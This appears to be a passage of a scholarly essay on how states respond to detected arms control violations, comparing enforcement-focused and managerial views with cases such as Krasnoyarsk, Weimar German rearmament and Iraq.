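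Her most telling example is New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons. Before the Senate voted, the State Department argued that a Russian leader thinking of cheating would have to consider America's ability to load many extra warheads onto its missiles and bombers. Russia later refused inspections and suspended its participation in February 2023, but the United States did not load the extra warheads.

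A lack of preparation explains this case less well than most, because the government had identified a response in advance, kept the ability to carry it out and described it in public. The State Department did announce countermeasures in June 2023. Rose Gottemoeller and Marshall Brown, who had helped to negotiate the treaty, wrote that the suspension did not jeopardize supreme American interests. Dodge calls their position absurd. But if Gottemoeller and Brown were right, the government may have decided that a buildup was not worthwhile. The case is a failure of will only if the government itself thought the violation serious enough to justify a buildup.

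Dodge also argues that agreements weaken the ability to respond. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in the 1990s and has kept to the terms of a comprehensive test ban that its Senate rejected. In her account, it has since lost much of its skill in designing and producing warheads. The Americans had a similar problem in 1961, when their laboratories were not ready to resume testing, but this time it has built up over three decades. The longer a treaty lasts, the longer it takes to restore the old balance, and a violator can plan for that delay.

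Dodge concludes that, on past practice, the United States would probably be more secure without arms control treaties. But refusing treaties helps only if a democracy without them arms itself in time, and one of her own examples casts doubt on that. She quotes the commentator Walter Lippmann's observation that neither German rearmament nor Hitler's conquests up to the invasion of Poland led the American government to take important measures to arm. The Senate had never approved the Versailles Treaty, so Washington did not have that agreement to protect. Its reluctance to pay for a response seems to have had other causes, which would remain if it gave up treaties.

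### What had changed by 2001

People who think governments can improve their response have mostly been supporters of arms control who worry that agreements are neglected once negotiated. Robert Einhorn reviewed the dispute over Soviet compliance in *Foreign Policy* in the winter of 1981–82, when Americans were arguing fiercely about whether arms control was any use against Moscow. Charles Floweree wrote in *The Washington Quarterly* in 1990 that maintaining agreements "deserves at least as much attention as the negotiations that produced them."

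Roberts, who cites both, made the fullest attempt to find out whether Iklé's pessimism still held after forty years. He described nine changes since 1961, some of which make an effective response more likely, some less likely, and several both.

| Change since 1961 | What helps a response | What hinders it |
|---|---|---|
| The United States has joined more than 30 arms control measures | Officials no longer assume that states keep their promises | Some states sign while intending to cheat |
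| Treaties have their own compliance bodies | Inspectors, forums and multilateral sanctions exist | A forum may only talk |
| Treaties cover chemical, biological and conventional arms | | The line between legal and illegal work is less clear |
| Most treaties have many parties | Members can form a coalition against a violator | Many members are in no danger, and a few states must do the organizing |
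| Governments dispute the evidence | | Allies distrust American claims |
| Activists, companies and the media take part | Permanent institutions keep an issue alive | Activists on both sides politicize it |
| Military options are wider | Governments can use defenses or preemptive strikes | States that gave up a weapon will not rebuild it |
| The Cold War has ended | The major powers broadly support the treaties | The worst violators are insular states with aggressive leaders |
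| Violations are no longer hypothetical | Governments have experience to learn from | Failures in Iraq and North Korea have damaged credibility |

Most of the improvements are in the means of responding. Iklé had doubted that governments could keep up economic sanctions, but by 2001 they could impose them through international bodies or aim them at particular companies that sold illegal weapons technology. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States in the 1990s, said sanctions played an important part in influencing its leaders. Permanent organizations also partly made up for how quickly the world's public forgets, because their staff keep working on a case after newspapers have dropped it.

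Most of the obstacles concern willingness to respond. Iklé wanted evidence that the public would accept as authoritative and impartial. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but it failed to persuade many friendly governments, which became slower to believe the next American charge. Roberts suspected that these governments also found it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to respond.

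American politics had a similar effect. Organizations that favored arms control showed little interest in violations because they felt they had to defend the treaties from attack. Their opponents treated each allegation as proof that arms control was foolish. Neither group had much reason to work on effective responses, so their quarrel over whether enforcement could succeed may have made success less likely.

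Roberts judged that the world was better equipped to enforce agreements than in 1961, but that "the problem itself has changed hardly at all." He conceded that history offers few examples of restored compliance except where the violator's regime changed, which is one of the pessimists' best arguments.

### The Security Council as final arbiter

Iklé had expected international organizations to help sustain the will to punish, but he hardly foresaw the role the United Nations Security Council would take on. The treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons make it the last resort for disputes over compliance or withdrawal that cannot be settled at a lower level. It can impose sanctions that bind all United Nations members and can authorize force, but any of its five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto such decisions.

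Roberts thought the five might act even when a violation did not endanger them, because their privileged position rests on the premise that they will cooperate against the gravest threats to peace. If Iraq and North Korea openly deployed weapons they had promised to give up, the five would look irrelevant at a time when other states were already questioning their privileges. In 1992 the five had declared the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat to peace, which in UN language is a step toward justifying force.

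This is an ingenious answer to Iklé because it gives the enforcers a stake that does not depend on the particular treaty, but that stake seems to have been too diffuse. On Iraq, some permanent members came to care more about resuming the oil trade, and they suspected that Washington meant to keep the sanctions as long as Saddam Hussein ruled. China had long been committed to non-interference, and Russia often defined its role by its distance from the United States. The United States had itself been in formal breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than two years because it had not passed the laws the treaty required.

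Roberts looked for alternatives and did not find a good one. He thought the secretary-general's mediation in Baghdad in 1998 had given Iraq a way around the Council. The United States could destroy illegal weapons by itself, and success might reassure states that had given up such weapons. But acting alone would also anger the governments that Washington would need for its next coalition. In a note, he made a more modest proposal to appoint a rapporteur who would brief the Council regularly on arms control problems. That would keep violations on the agenda, though it would not remove a veto.

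### A program for restoring compliance

Iklé had called for a program to deter evasion. Roberts wanted to add a program to reverse it, because by 2001 at least two governments had already cheated and deterring them was no longer possible.

The tasks differ because a state that has already cheated has paid for its weapons and may have survived the first penalties. The injured parties have to make returning to compliance better for it than continuing to cheat. American leaders got this wrong in the dispute over Iraq by suggesting that sanctions would remain until Saddam Hussein fell, even if inspectors declared Iraq free of banned weapons. This left him little reason to disarm.

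But making it easier for a violator to return to compliance can weaken deterrence. In the earlier example, a violator gains 10 if nobody responds and loses 20 if somebody does, so the treaty deters it when *p·r* is above one third. Suppose other governments learn from the case that a violator can negotiate its return and end up only 5 worse off than if it had complied. The threshold rises to two thirds, and a treaty with *p·r* of 0.40 no longer deters such a state. A program for restoring compliance therefore has to offer relief while ensuring that the violator still loses overall, and the violator may refuse those terms. Roberts did not explain how to do both.

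### Planning the response before signing

Koch and colleagues argued that a government should first ask whether an agreement serves the national interest, and drop it if it does not. If the government goes ahead, it should identify the most likely violations before signing and decide, as far as it can, how it would respond to each.

They proposed giving part of this job to a "red team," a group of officials who think like the adversary. The Reagan administration had created one in 1982 to work out how the Soviets might evade their obligations. The new team would start earlier and help decide whether to negotiate at all. The authors also advised governments not to announce red lines they were unwilling to enforce.

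A government may be reluctant to let a treaty partner know that it is planning for cheating. Koch and colleagues thought it should do so anyway, because preparations can deter a potential violator only if it knows about them. They also acknowledged that planners can miss a lot. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed their 1972 treaty on missile defenses, American officials thought an illegal early-warning radar was very unlikely because it would be almost impossible to hide. The Soviet Union later built one at Krasnoyarsk. Preparing responses is even harder for treaties with many parties, since the members would have to agree in advance on how to respond to a violation by one of them.

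Planning helps with the practical side of a response. Officials can buy equipment, draft sanctions and consult allies before they need them. A plan may not create the will to use it, since Wallop's politicians would still have an election to win. But a published plan may make inaction harder to defend. Dodge, despite her pessimism, wants Congress to demand an analysis of likely violations and to make each administration state concrete consequences. She accepts that these statements would not bind later governments, but they would give Congress a standard to hold those governments to. A leader who ignored a violation would have to explain why the announced consequence had not followed. Snapback, a rule that restores suspended sanctions unless a new decision stops it, goes further because the penalty takes effect if leaders do nothing.

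So the two groups overlap in practice. Dodge also wants a red team for every negotiation and a weapons complex that can respond quickly to violations. These measures are worthwhile only if democracies can learn to respond, and her advice to refuse agreements applies mainly if Washington does not make such changes.

Christopher Ford, a former assistant secretary of state who spoke at the symposium that Trachtenberg moderated, took a position between the two. He said that he was not a die-hard skeptic and that arms control needed "tough love." He argued that wanting an agreement too much distorts decisions about whether to enter it, when to leave it, whether to admit that the other side is cheating, and how to respond. He applied Iklé's question to the INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. More than ten years passed between Russia's first illegal test and the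 American announcement of withdrawal. Ford called this "disgracefully long," a criticism that assumes the government could have acted sooner.

### Fixed trait or poor preparation?

If weak responses are a fixed trait of democracies, they should persist whatever a government does beforehand. Evidence for this would be a government that planned and announced a response, had the means to carry it out, and still failed to do so after a violation it considered serious. Several such cases, under different parties and in different countries, would make a strong argument for refusing agreements with states that are likely to cheat. New START comes close, but the people involved disagree about how serious the violation was.

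If poor preparation causes weak responses, the same government should respond faster and more firmly to violations it has prepared for than to unprepared ones with similar stakes. Differences in how democracies respond to the same violation also count against the view that weak response is a fixed trait of democracies. Ford recalled that Britain accepted the American findings on Russia's missile sooner than France and Germany did. A weak response from a government that had prepared nothing fits both explanations, so it cannot show which is right.

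The third possibility is that the response depends mainly on what each side has at stake, which Koch and colleagues suspected may matter most. In three of their four cases, the violator generally cared far more about keeping its weapons than the enforcers cared about removing them. The exception was the Krasnoyarsk radar. Two American administrations insisted for over six years that Moscow dismantle it, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that democracies always protect the agreement. The case does not show that preparation works either, because the Americans had thought such a violation unlikely, and the change of leadership in Moscow may have decided the outcome.

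If stakes explain most of the difference, a government should choose agreements whose violation would endanger the states that have to respond, and it should be wary of relying on distant states. Preparation would still help, but mostly where states were already likely to be willing to act.

All four cases began with a violation, which the authors acknowledge may skew their sample. If a state decides not to cheat because it expects a well-prepared response, there is no violation to study. A fair test of the builders' advice would compare treaties that had planned responses with similar treaties that did not, including treaties that nobody broke.

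## The view that verification works without a threat of punishment

Iklé had in mind a government that weighs the gain from cheating against what others would do if they found out. The people who later cited him, whether they wanted to refuse agreements or prepare responses, did not question that assumption. Abram and Antonia Chayes, American lawyers who had both served in government, thought it fit only a small share of cases where states fail to keep a treaty. Other writers accept that some governments calculate this way, but argue that exposure alone can deter them, or that verification mainly serves parties with no wish to cheat.

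### Breaches that nobody planned

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that states generally keep their treaties. They admit that nobody can prove this, partly because it is unclear how to count compliance. For example, Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but continued to respect its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. The opposite assumption, that states keep their treaties only when it benefits them, is just as hard to prove. They also find it less useful, because it directs attention to military and economic sanctions, which are costly, hard to organize and therefore rare.

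Their assumption rests partly on how governments work. Officials don't have time to recalculate the value of every treaty, so following the rules becomes routine, and anyone who proposes an outright violation has a lot of persuading to do. States also choose whether to sign. By the time a state does, its ministries have usually argued for years with each other and with foreign governments, and the text reflects at least some of what the state wants. Most officials also believe they ought to obey the law.

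When a state does fall short, unclear language is often the reason. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic weapons prohibited deliberate concealment that impeded verification, yet the United States put opaque shelters over its missile silos while working on them. The SALT II negotiators later settled the question with an explicit rule about such shelters. Other states lack the means to comply. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption. Most of the rest were developing countries that needed technical help. Some obligations take time to meet, so a check partway through can make a state look worse than it is.

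A penalty would not have clarified the rule on shelters or trained anyone to collect data. The pair therefore prefer open information, better ways of settling disputes, and technical and financial help. Their 1995 book, *The New Sovereignty*, opposes the usual search for treaties with "teeth." Political scientists call this the managerial school, because it treats poor compliance as a problem for the parties to manage together.

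These explanations apply much less to Iklé's own subject. Chayes and Chayes themselves point out that any state, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The same is true of underground tests, which no government conducts because it lacks money or needs more time to adjust. Incapacity and delay can excuse a state for failing to do something it promised, such as destroying missiles or filing reports, but they rarely excuse it for doing something it promised not to do. Ambiguity can excuse a prohibited act, but a clearly written ban removes most ambiguity.

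Their account of why states feel bound by treaties also includes a response. They argue that if the Soviet Union had built a missile defense with no treaty in force, the United States would have made a limited countermove, but that building the same system in breach of the 1972 treaty would have provoked "a hostile reaction across the board" and damaged relations for a long time. Iklé wanted a potential violator to expect something close to this. The United States stayed in the treaty throughout the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, so they may have overestimated the reaction, at least to smaller breaches.

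### Easy treaties and hard ones

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states comply with most treaties and that enforcement is rare. They doubt that this makes enforcement unimportant, and illustrate why with a story about a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have hurt music teaching. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. Both sets of orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, without considering that her own orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

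Governments also choose which treaties to sign. If they expect weak enforcement, they will mostly sign treaties that hardly tempt anyone to cheat, so compliance will be high. A fair comparison of treaties must account for how far each one makes states depart from what they would have done anyway, which Downs and colleagues call its depth.

Their model shows why depth matters. Two states start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them by equal amounts. Each would gain for a while by cheating, and if one does, the other abandons the agreement for some number of periods. This deters cheating if

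*D* < *B*·(*d* + *d*² + … + *d*ᵀ),

where *D* is the one-time gain from cheating, *B* is what the agreement is worth to the cheat in each period, *T* is the length of the punishment and *d* is how much a state values the next period compared with this one. (The notation here is simpler than theirs.) With *d* at 0.95, their figure, a two-period punishment costs the cheat about 1.85 periods' worth of benefits and a permanent one costs 19. As tariff cuts get deeper, the temptation grows faster than the benefits. A 5 percent cut needs a punishment of two periods. The deepest cut that any punishment can sustain is about 37 percent, and it takes a threat to abandon the agreement forever.

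The numbers depend on the example, but the effect should have the same direction wherever cheating gets more tempting as limits tighten. Arms control fits that condition fairly well. SALT II would have let the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads grow by 40 percent by 1985, and total nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent. Good compliance with such limits would be weak evidence of what states would do under a treaty that really constrained them.

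The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships, was more ambitious and had more violations. One Japanese cruiser and one Italian cruiser each exceeded its announced size by 20 percent, which is hard to blame on vague wording or a lack of means. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged a response to those it knew or suspected. Downs and colleagues cite Iklé to argue that transparency matters mainly because of the reaction that follows.

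They also have to account for some deep agreements that had little enforcement. The INF Treaty eliminated a class of missiles, and START, the first treaty to reduce long-range nuclear arsenals, cut warheads by about 40 percent. They reply that these treaties may look deeper than they were, because the cuts would be measured against a Soviet system that no longer existed. This reply fits START better than the INF Treaty, which the two sides signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. A change in what Moscow wanted probably explains both treaties better than enforcement or good management. The authors grant something similar for trade, where they think new ideas and shifting prices have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined.

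Oil tankers are a useful test because both schools cite them as evidence. From 1954 to 1978 an international agreement limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, and actual discharges ran at three to thirty times the limit. Regulators then began requiring tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and almost every owner complied. Ronald Mitchell, a political scientist of the managerial school, studied the change. An inspector in port can see whether a ship has the tanks, while a discharge on the open ocean is difficult to catch. But port authorities could also detain a ship that lacked the tanks, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, far more than the typical fine. Detection and punishment improved together, so the case can't show how much either would have achieved by itself.

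This difficulty affects the whole dispute. Beth Simmons, a political scientist who reviewed the research on treaty violations, notes that governments write treaties for a purpose and do not join them at random. A treaty's effect is therefore hard to separate from the effect of that purpose, and the statistical methods for doing so are highly imperfect. Downs and his coauthors show that high compliance is weak evidence against enforcement, but not that enforcement would make deep arms treaties work. The few deep treaties they discuss provide conflicting evidence.

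Iklé expected governments to lose their nerve after a violation. Downs and colleagues, writing about trade agreements, add that leaders may prefer weak penalties from the start, because a recession or a powerful industry might one day give them a reason to cheat. They set the penalty high enough to prevent constant cheating and low enough to bear when they need to cheat. If the same is true in arms control, some treaties have a low *r* because the governments that negotiated them wanted it, and better planning would not change it.

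### Proving compliance to a worried partner

Antonia Chayes (2006) identifies two functions of verification, deterring cheating and providing reassurance. A government may be willing to limit its weapons but refuse because it fears being the only one to do so. Inspections let the other side prove that it is complying.

Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 4 and an arms race at 2. Complying while its partner secretly arms is worth 0. Arming while its partner complies is worth only 3, because weapons are expensive and the state does not want to attack anyone. If it thinks its partner will comply with probability *q*, complying is worth 4*q* and arming is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so it complies when *q* is above two thirds. At even odds it will arm, although it would prefer mutual restraint. Inspections that raise its confidence to 80 percent would lead it to comply without any threat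 of punishment.

Game theorists call this an assurance game. If the value of arming against a compliant partner rises from 3 to 5, it becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which arming is the better choice however much the state trusts its partner. Verification then helps only if the two sides deal with each other repeatedly and each adjusts to what it learns. A state that cheats gains 1 in the first period. If its partner finds out, the state is 2 worse off in every later period if the partner stops complying, but keeps gaining the extra 1 if the partner does nothing.

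Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, observes that the repeated prisoner's dilemma had dominated research on international institutions since the mid-1980s. In that model, institutions supply information about compliance, which supports reciprocity or reputation. Both depend on how other states use that information. Much of what people call reassurance is therefore deterrence, since each side complies partly because it expects the other to stop complying if it cheats.

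Withdrawal counts as a response in Iklé's sense. It belongs with his restorative measures, because the injured party returns to what it would have done without a treaty. It is also the only punishment in the tariff model, where the injured state stops complying. Arms control treaties make withdrawal legally simple. According to Chayes and Chayes, all the American-Soviet agreements allowed a party to leave at short notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests, and international law lets a state suspend a treaty after a serious breach by the other side.

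This threat is easier to believe than a threat to punish because carrying it out requires no sacrifice. In the example, a state whose partner has begun to arm gets 0 if it keeps complying and 2 if it arms as well, so withdrawing is in its own interest.

But that holds only when the violation is large. If the partner cheats a little, the treaty might still be worth 3.5 to the injured party, which would be foolish to trade it for an arms race worth 2. Chayes and Chayes describe something like this in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration sent Congress long lists of alleged Soviet violations but made no serious move to withdraw. In their view, the violations did not threaten American security or the basic bargain that neither side would deploy missile defenses. They compare this to highway police who ignore drivers going ten miles an hour over the limit. The comparison is reasonable, but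 a violator can work out roughly how much cheating will be tolerated and cheat up to that point. Withdrawal is an even less precise response when a treaty has many members, because it also hurts those that have complied.

The history of spy satellites seems to show that rivals can accept being watched without a threat of punishment. SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, a chapter of Krass's 1985 study, recounts that Moscow first condemned American photographic satellites as illegal, then dropped its objection in 1963 without explanation, though no treaty required it to. The chapter suggests that Soviet officials had realized how useful their own satellites would be, and that mutual observation would help stabilize the competition. The United States had also begun work on an anti-satellite weapon, partly to deter attacks on its satellites by threatening to retaliate in kind. But that threat may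 have made little difference, because the Soviet Union had good reasons to tolerate the satellites anyway.

For verification to reassure a government, that government must also be willing to believe the evidence. A government convinced of its rival's bad faith can take an inspection that finds no violations as proof that the rival hides things well. Krass, writing for SIPRI, thought political changes elsewhere were far more likely to alter attitudes toward verification than progress in verification was to improve the political climate.

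### Exposure as a deterrent

The managerial school also thought verification could deter deliberate cheats. In a passage that Downs and colleagues quote, Chayes and Chayes argued that likely discovery lowers the expected benefits of a violation and "would thus deter violation regardless of the prospect of sanctions." This contradicts Iklé, and it can be true when the benefits depend on secrecy.

Suppose a hidden missile force costs 3 to build and is worth 10 if it stays secret but only 2 if others discover it. With a 50 percent chance of discovery, it is worth 6 on average, so the government gains by building it. At 95 percent, it is worth 2.4, so the government is better off not building it, even if nobody would impose a sanction. But the force loses value on discovery mostly because rivals can plan around it, by moving their own forces or improving their defenses. They are still reacting,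 though they don't need a coalition or a public accusation to do so. The argument is much weaker for a nuclear test, because the test data keep their value after discovery.

General Berger's "deterrence by detection" combines these effects. Besides publicizing what an adversary did, he wanted to learn how it was positioning itself for battle, which helps a defender whether or not the adversary feels shame. In December 2022, Bilal Saab of the Middle East Institute and Frank McKenzie, a retired general who had commanded American forces in the region, applied the idea to Iran. Trachtenberg reports their argument that letting Tehran know it was being watched might be the cheapest and most effective way to deter its covert attacks. They pointed to 2019, when the United States flew surveillance drones over Iranian troops to show them they were being watched. But in September of that year, drones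 and missiles hit Saudi Arabia's main oil processing plant, an attack that Washington blamed on Iran, so the evidence from 2019 is mixed.

In his rebuttal, Trachtenberg cites American warnings in February 2023 that China was considering sending lethal weapons to Russia. Press reports later described Chinese shipments of assault rifles, drone parts and enough smokeless powder for at least 80 million rounds of ammunition, while the Pentagon said it had seen no lethal weapons transferred for use on the battlefield. Exposure may have kept Beijing from openly arming Russia while trade in less conspicuous goods continued, or Beijing may never have intended to go further. The case does not test whether exposure works without a threat, because Washington had warned of a "serious problem" if China went ahead.

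The same is true of the disclosures before the invasion of Ukraine, which came with threats of severe sanctions. On 21 February 2022, days before he invaded, Putin said publicly that he expected the West to impose them. If the case refutes deterrence by exposure, it also counts against deterrence by threatened sanctions, and Trachtenberg accepts that threats of punishment sometimes fail. The case does support his more basic point that neither exposure nor threatened sanctions will stop a leader who thinks the prize is worth the consequences. American officials claimed a smaller success, saying the disclosures had forced Russia to change its tactics and had disrupted its propaganda. That made the operation harder but did not prevent it. Publishing intelligence can also reveal how a government obtained it, which may make the next violation harder to detect.

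### Certainty and severity

Criminology seems to offer better evidence that detection deters. Daniel Nagin, a criminologist who has reviewed decades of research, concludes that a higher chance of being caught deters crime more effectively than a harsher sentence. If this were also true of states, governments should focus on monitoring and worry less about how to respond to violations.

But detection has different consequences for a burglar than for a state. Police who identify a burglar can arrest him, and the arrest is already a penalty. He may spend a night in a cell, pay a lawyer and lose his job before any court considers the case. Prosecutors and judges then take over. Dealing with him is their job, and unlike governments responding to a violation, they don't also have to negotiate trade agreements with the offender. When inspectors catch a state, nothing comparable happens automatically.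 The research therefore measures the effect of detection where some consequence normally follows, and it can't show what detection would do where none does.

In the earlier model, a higher chance of arrest is closer to a rise in *p·r* than to a rise in *p* alone. Read that way, Nagin's conclusion supports Iklé's concern with whether a response will come. It also counts against making up for an unreliable response by threatening a severe one. This fits the earlier result that a moderate punishment can deter where a severe but doubtful one fails.

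Even this may not fully apply to states. Many offenders act on impulse, and few know the sentence they risk, which helps explain why longer sentences do so little to deter crime. A secret weapons program takes years and many officials to plan, and someone in the government will probably ask what sanctions would cost. States may therefore respond more to the severity of punishment than criminals do. However, the leader who approves the program may expect to leave office before any punishment comes.

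One part of the research does support the view that monitoring alone can deter. Nagin distinguishes between the role of police in catching offenders and their role as guardians, whose presence makes a crime unattractive. Inspectors stationed permanently at a plant may have a similar effect, even if their own government would be slow to punish a violation, because diverting material in front of them is difficult.

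### Which violators need a threat

Iklé's premise matters least when a state has misread a rule, missed a deadline or lacked the means to comply. Punishing such a state may even drive it out of an agreement it wanted to stay in. The premise also matters little for a state that prefers mutual restraint and only needs to know that others are showing restraint too. Exposure may be enough to deter a violation when the stakes are low, or when the forbidden activity is worth little once others know of it.

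The argument in "After Detection, What?" holds for a government that wants the banned weapon badly and can keep most of the weapon's value after discovery. Even Chayes and Chayes, who founded the managerial school, describe states treating such cases differently. They note that American pressure ended programs in South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s to build reprocessing plants, which can produce material for bombs, and that the Security Council imposed exceptionally harsh inspections on Iraq. They expect tolerance for violations to shrink as other parties come to depend more on a state's compliance.

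The injured party often can't tell at first whether a violation is deliberate. A deliberate cheat has good reason to claim an honest misunderstanding, and the consultations that would help an honest state give the cheat more time. In the 1980s some American observers thought this had already happened. The Soviet Union had put early-warning radars as far as 400 kilometers from its border, although the treaty on missile defenses required them to be on the country's periphery. The treaty's wording left room for dispute, and the United States did not react. The observers believed this encouraged Moscow to build the next radar at Krasnoyarsk, 700 kilometers from the nearest border.

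## What states did after detecting violations

In 2018, Koch and colleagues compared four cases to learn why states break arms control agreements and what happens when others find out. The cases were the Krasnoyarsk radar, German rearmament between the world wars, Iraq's weapons programs after the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea's nuclear program. Two later disputes, over a Russian missile and Iran's uranium, extend the record to October 2026.

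### The design of the 2018 study

The three authors answered the same twelve questions for each case. The first five concern the violator: whether its form of government made cheating more likely, what it hoped to gain and expected to suffer, whether it had accepted the agreement freely, what weaknesses in the agreement it could exploit, and how easily it could hide the banned capability. The sixth is whether the detected violation looked blatant or ambiguous. The next five cover the response: who responded and how far they agreed, what they did, whether they combined rewards with penalties, how the violator resisted, and which side had more at stake. The last is why deterrence failed and why attempts to restore compliance succeeded or failed.

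The historical cases were chosen because nobody disputes the violations and because each lasted long enough to show how the two sides adjusted to each other. They differ in other ways. Germany's violations involved mainly conventional forces, Iraq and North Korea were building weapons of mass destruction, and the Soviet radar was not a weapon. A pattern that appears in all four is therefore more interesting than one found in four similar disputes. But four cases are too few to separate the effect of one answer from the effects of the other eleven.

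### German rearmament, 1919–1935

The Treaty of Versailles, which took effect in January 1920, limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines, military aircraft and chemical weapons. Allied control commissions could go anywhere in Germany as often as they liked.

At first the Allies backed up their findings with threats that worked. At the Spa conference in the summer of 1920, they threatened to occupy German territory unless Germany cut its army and ended compulsory service, and Germany quickly met most of their demands. A year later they threatened to occupy the Ruhr, an industrial region, and Germany gave in again, this time under a new government.

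In December 1924 the Allies' inspectors reported that Germany had rebuilt its general staff, which the Treaty of Versailles had abolished, and was training volunteers and keeping excess equipment. Germany proposed a security treaty, which led to the Locarno Pact of October 1925, for which the British, French and German foreign ministers received the Nobel Peace Prize. Allied troops left the northern Rhineland the following January, and the inspection commissions closed a year later with most of the violations unresolved.

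Shortly before the Allied arms inspections in Germany ended, Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of government, described Germany's evasions at length to its parliament. The Allies had long known about all of them except the secret military cooperation with the Soviet Union, and the public exposure did not change their plans to end the inspections.

Germany resisted enforcement. The Allies had required it to set up a liaison committee, but the committee's officers delayed inspectors, and staff at the sites usually knew about surprise visits in advance. Krupp, the arms manufacturer, designed tanks that it called tractors. German firms developed submarines abroad, which the treaty did not clearly forbid. When the Allies caught a violation, German officials conceded a little and played down the rest. The British tended to believe them, because Britain wanted a stable Germany and worried about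 French dominance. The French did not believe them, but after occupying the Ruhr in 1923 over unpaid reparations, France felt it could not act without Britain.

Hitler renounced the military clauses of the Treaty of Versailles in March 1935, and the Allies protested. That June, Britain signed an agreement allowing Germany a navy 35 percent the size of its own, which ended the treaty's naval limits. When German troops entered the demilitarized Rhineland in 1936, France was ready to act only if Britain joined it, and Britain said the matter belonged to the League of Nations. According to Koch and colleagues, historians agree that military action would have succeeded quickly. The Allies had greatly overestimated German strength, with Hitler's encouragement.

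The threats of 1920 and 1921 are some of the study's best evidence that a response can change a violator's behavior. They are also hard to copy, because the Allies were threatening to occupy a country they had just defeated. The authors suspect that the threats increased German resentment of the treaty.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983–1993

The 1972 treaty on missile defenses allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because a large radar farther inland might also help guide interceptors. Such radars took five to seven years to build, so American officials expected their construction to be an early sign of a nationwide defense.

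In July 1983 American intelligence found a radar near Krasnoyarsk, facing northeast across Siberia. Analysts thought construction had started in 1981 or 1982. Former Soviet officials say that a legal site in the far north would have been very expensive to build on because of the permafrost, and that they expected Washington to treat the violation as a technicality.

Washington did very little to back up its demand that Moscow dismantle the radar. In May 1986 Reagan announced that he was ending the policy of observing SALT II and speeding up a cruise missile program, but he was responding to Soviet violations in general, not to the radar specifically. In March 1987 he told Congress that compliance was "an essential prerequisite for future arms control agreements," but he signed the INF Treaty nine months later. In 1988 the Defense Department wanted to declare a material breach, which would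 have given the United States legal grounds to end the missile defense treaty. The State Department objected, and the government never made the declaration.

Moscow first claimed that the radar tracked objects in space, although it pointed toward the horizon. Under Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985, it offered to stop work if the United States stopped work on radars in Greenland and Britain, or to remove the equipment if Washington promised not to leave the treaty. Gorbachev also suggested turning the site into an international space center. Washington refused each time. In September 1989 Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions, and a month later his foreign minister publicly called it a clear violation. In 1992 Washington agreed in principle that Russia could turn what remained into a furniture factory.

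Koch and colleagues give most of the credit to American firmness and some to Gorbachev, but that ranking is uncertain. The American demand hardly changed in six years, so it can't by itself explain why Moscow gave in when it did. Neither can Gorbachev's accession, since he defended the radar for more than four years. Perhaps he came to value relations with the West and control over the Soviet military more than the radar, while American persistence kept him from having them and the radar. His predecessors cared less about those relations, so they might never have given in to the same demand.

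If so, the prospect of losing a better relationship with Washington was what mattered, and that would be a penalty in Iklé's sense even though nobody had announced it as one. But Washington had already signed a major treaty with Gorbachev while the radar was still standing, so he had reason to doubt that it would make him choose between the radar and better relations.

### Iraq, 1991–2003

The ceasefire resolution of April 1991 ordered Iraq to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs, along with its longer-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and a new UN commission, UNSCOM, carried out the inspections. Iraq declared that it had no nuclear or biological weapons program, but by September 1991 inspections had proved the nuclear declaration false. The biological program came out fully only after August 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law,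 who had run the weapons programs, fled to Jordan. Iraqi officials expected him to talk, so they hurried to reveal much of it themselves.

The main penalty, sweeping economic sanctions, was already in place. The Security Council had imposed them in August 1990 over Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and kept them in force after the war. Roberts thinks the existing arms control treaties were essential to creating the will to impose such harsh terms. The sanctions had no end date, and lifting them would take a new decision that the United States could veto, so nobody had to organize a new coalition each time inspectors caught Iraq lying.

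Iraq tried to evade the inspectors and weaken the coalition at the same time. It cleaned up sites before visits and created a directorate to follow the inspection teams. CIA analysts later described a pattern of "cheat and retreat," in which Iraq hid something and, after inspectors discovered it, secretly tried to correct the violation without keeping records. Iraq reportedly used bribes and business deals to gain support from Russia and France, and it exploited a program that let it sell oil to pay for food.

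In late 1998 Iraq again obstructed the inspections, and the United States and Britain bombed it for 70 hours. The study judges the bombing to have been counterproductive, and inspectors did not return for almost four years. Support for enforcement was also weakening. When the Council set up a new inspection body in December 1999, China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained. Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002, when it feared an invasion, and the United States and its allies invaded the following March.

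They found almost no banned weapons. UNSCOM had overseen the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, and the IAEA had removed all the nuclear material that Iraq could have used in a bomb. Iraq had destroyed most of its undeclared weapons soon after the 1991 war, without inspectors present, and could not prove it. American investigators later concluded that Saddam had planned to rebuild some of these programs once sanctions ended.

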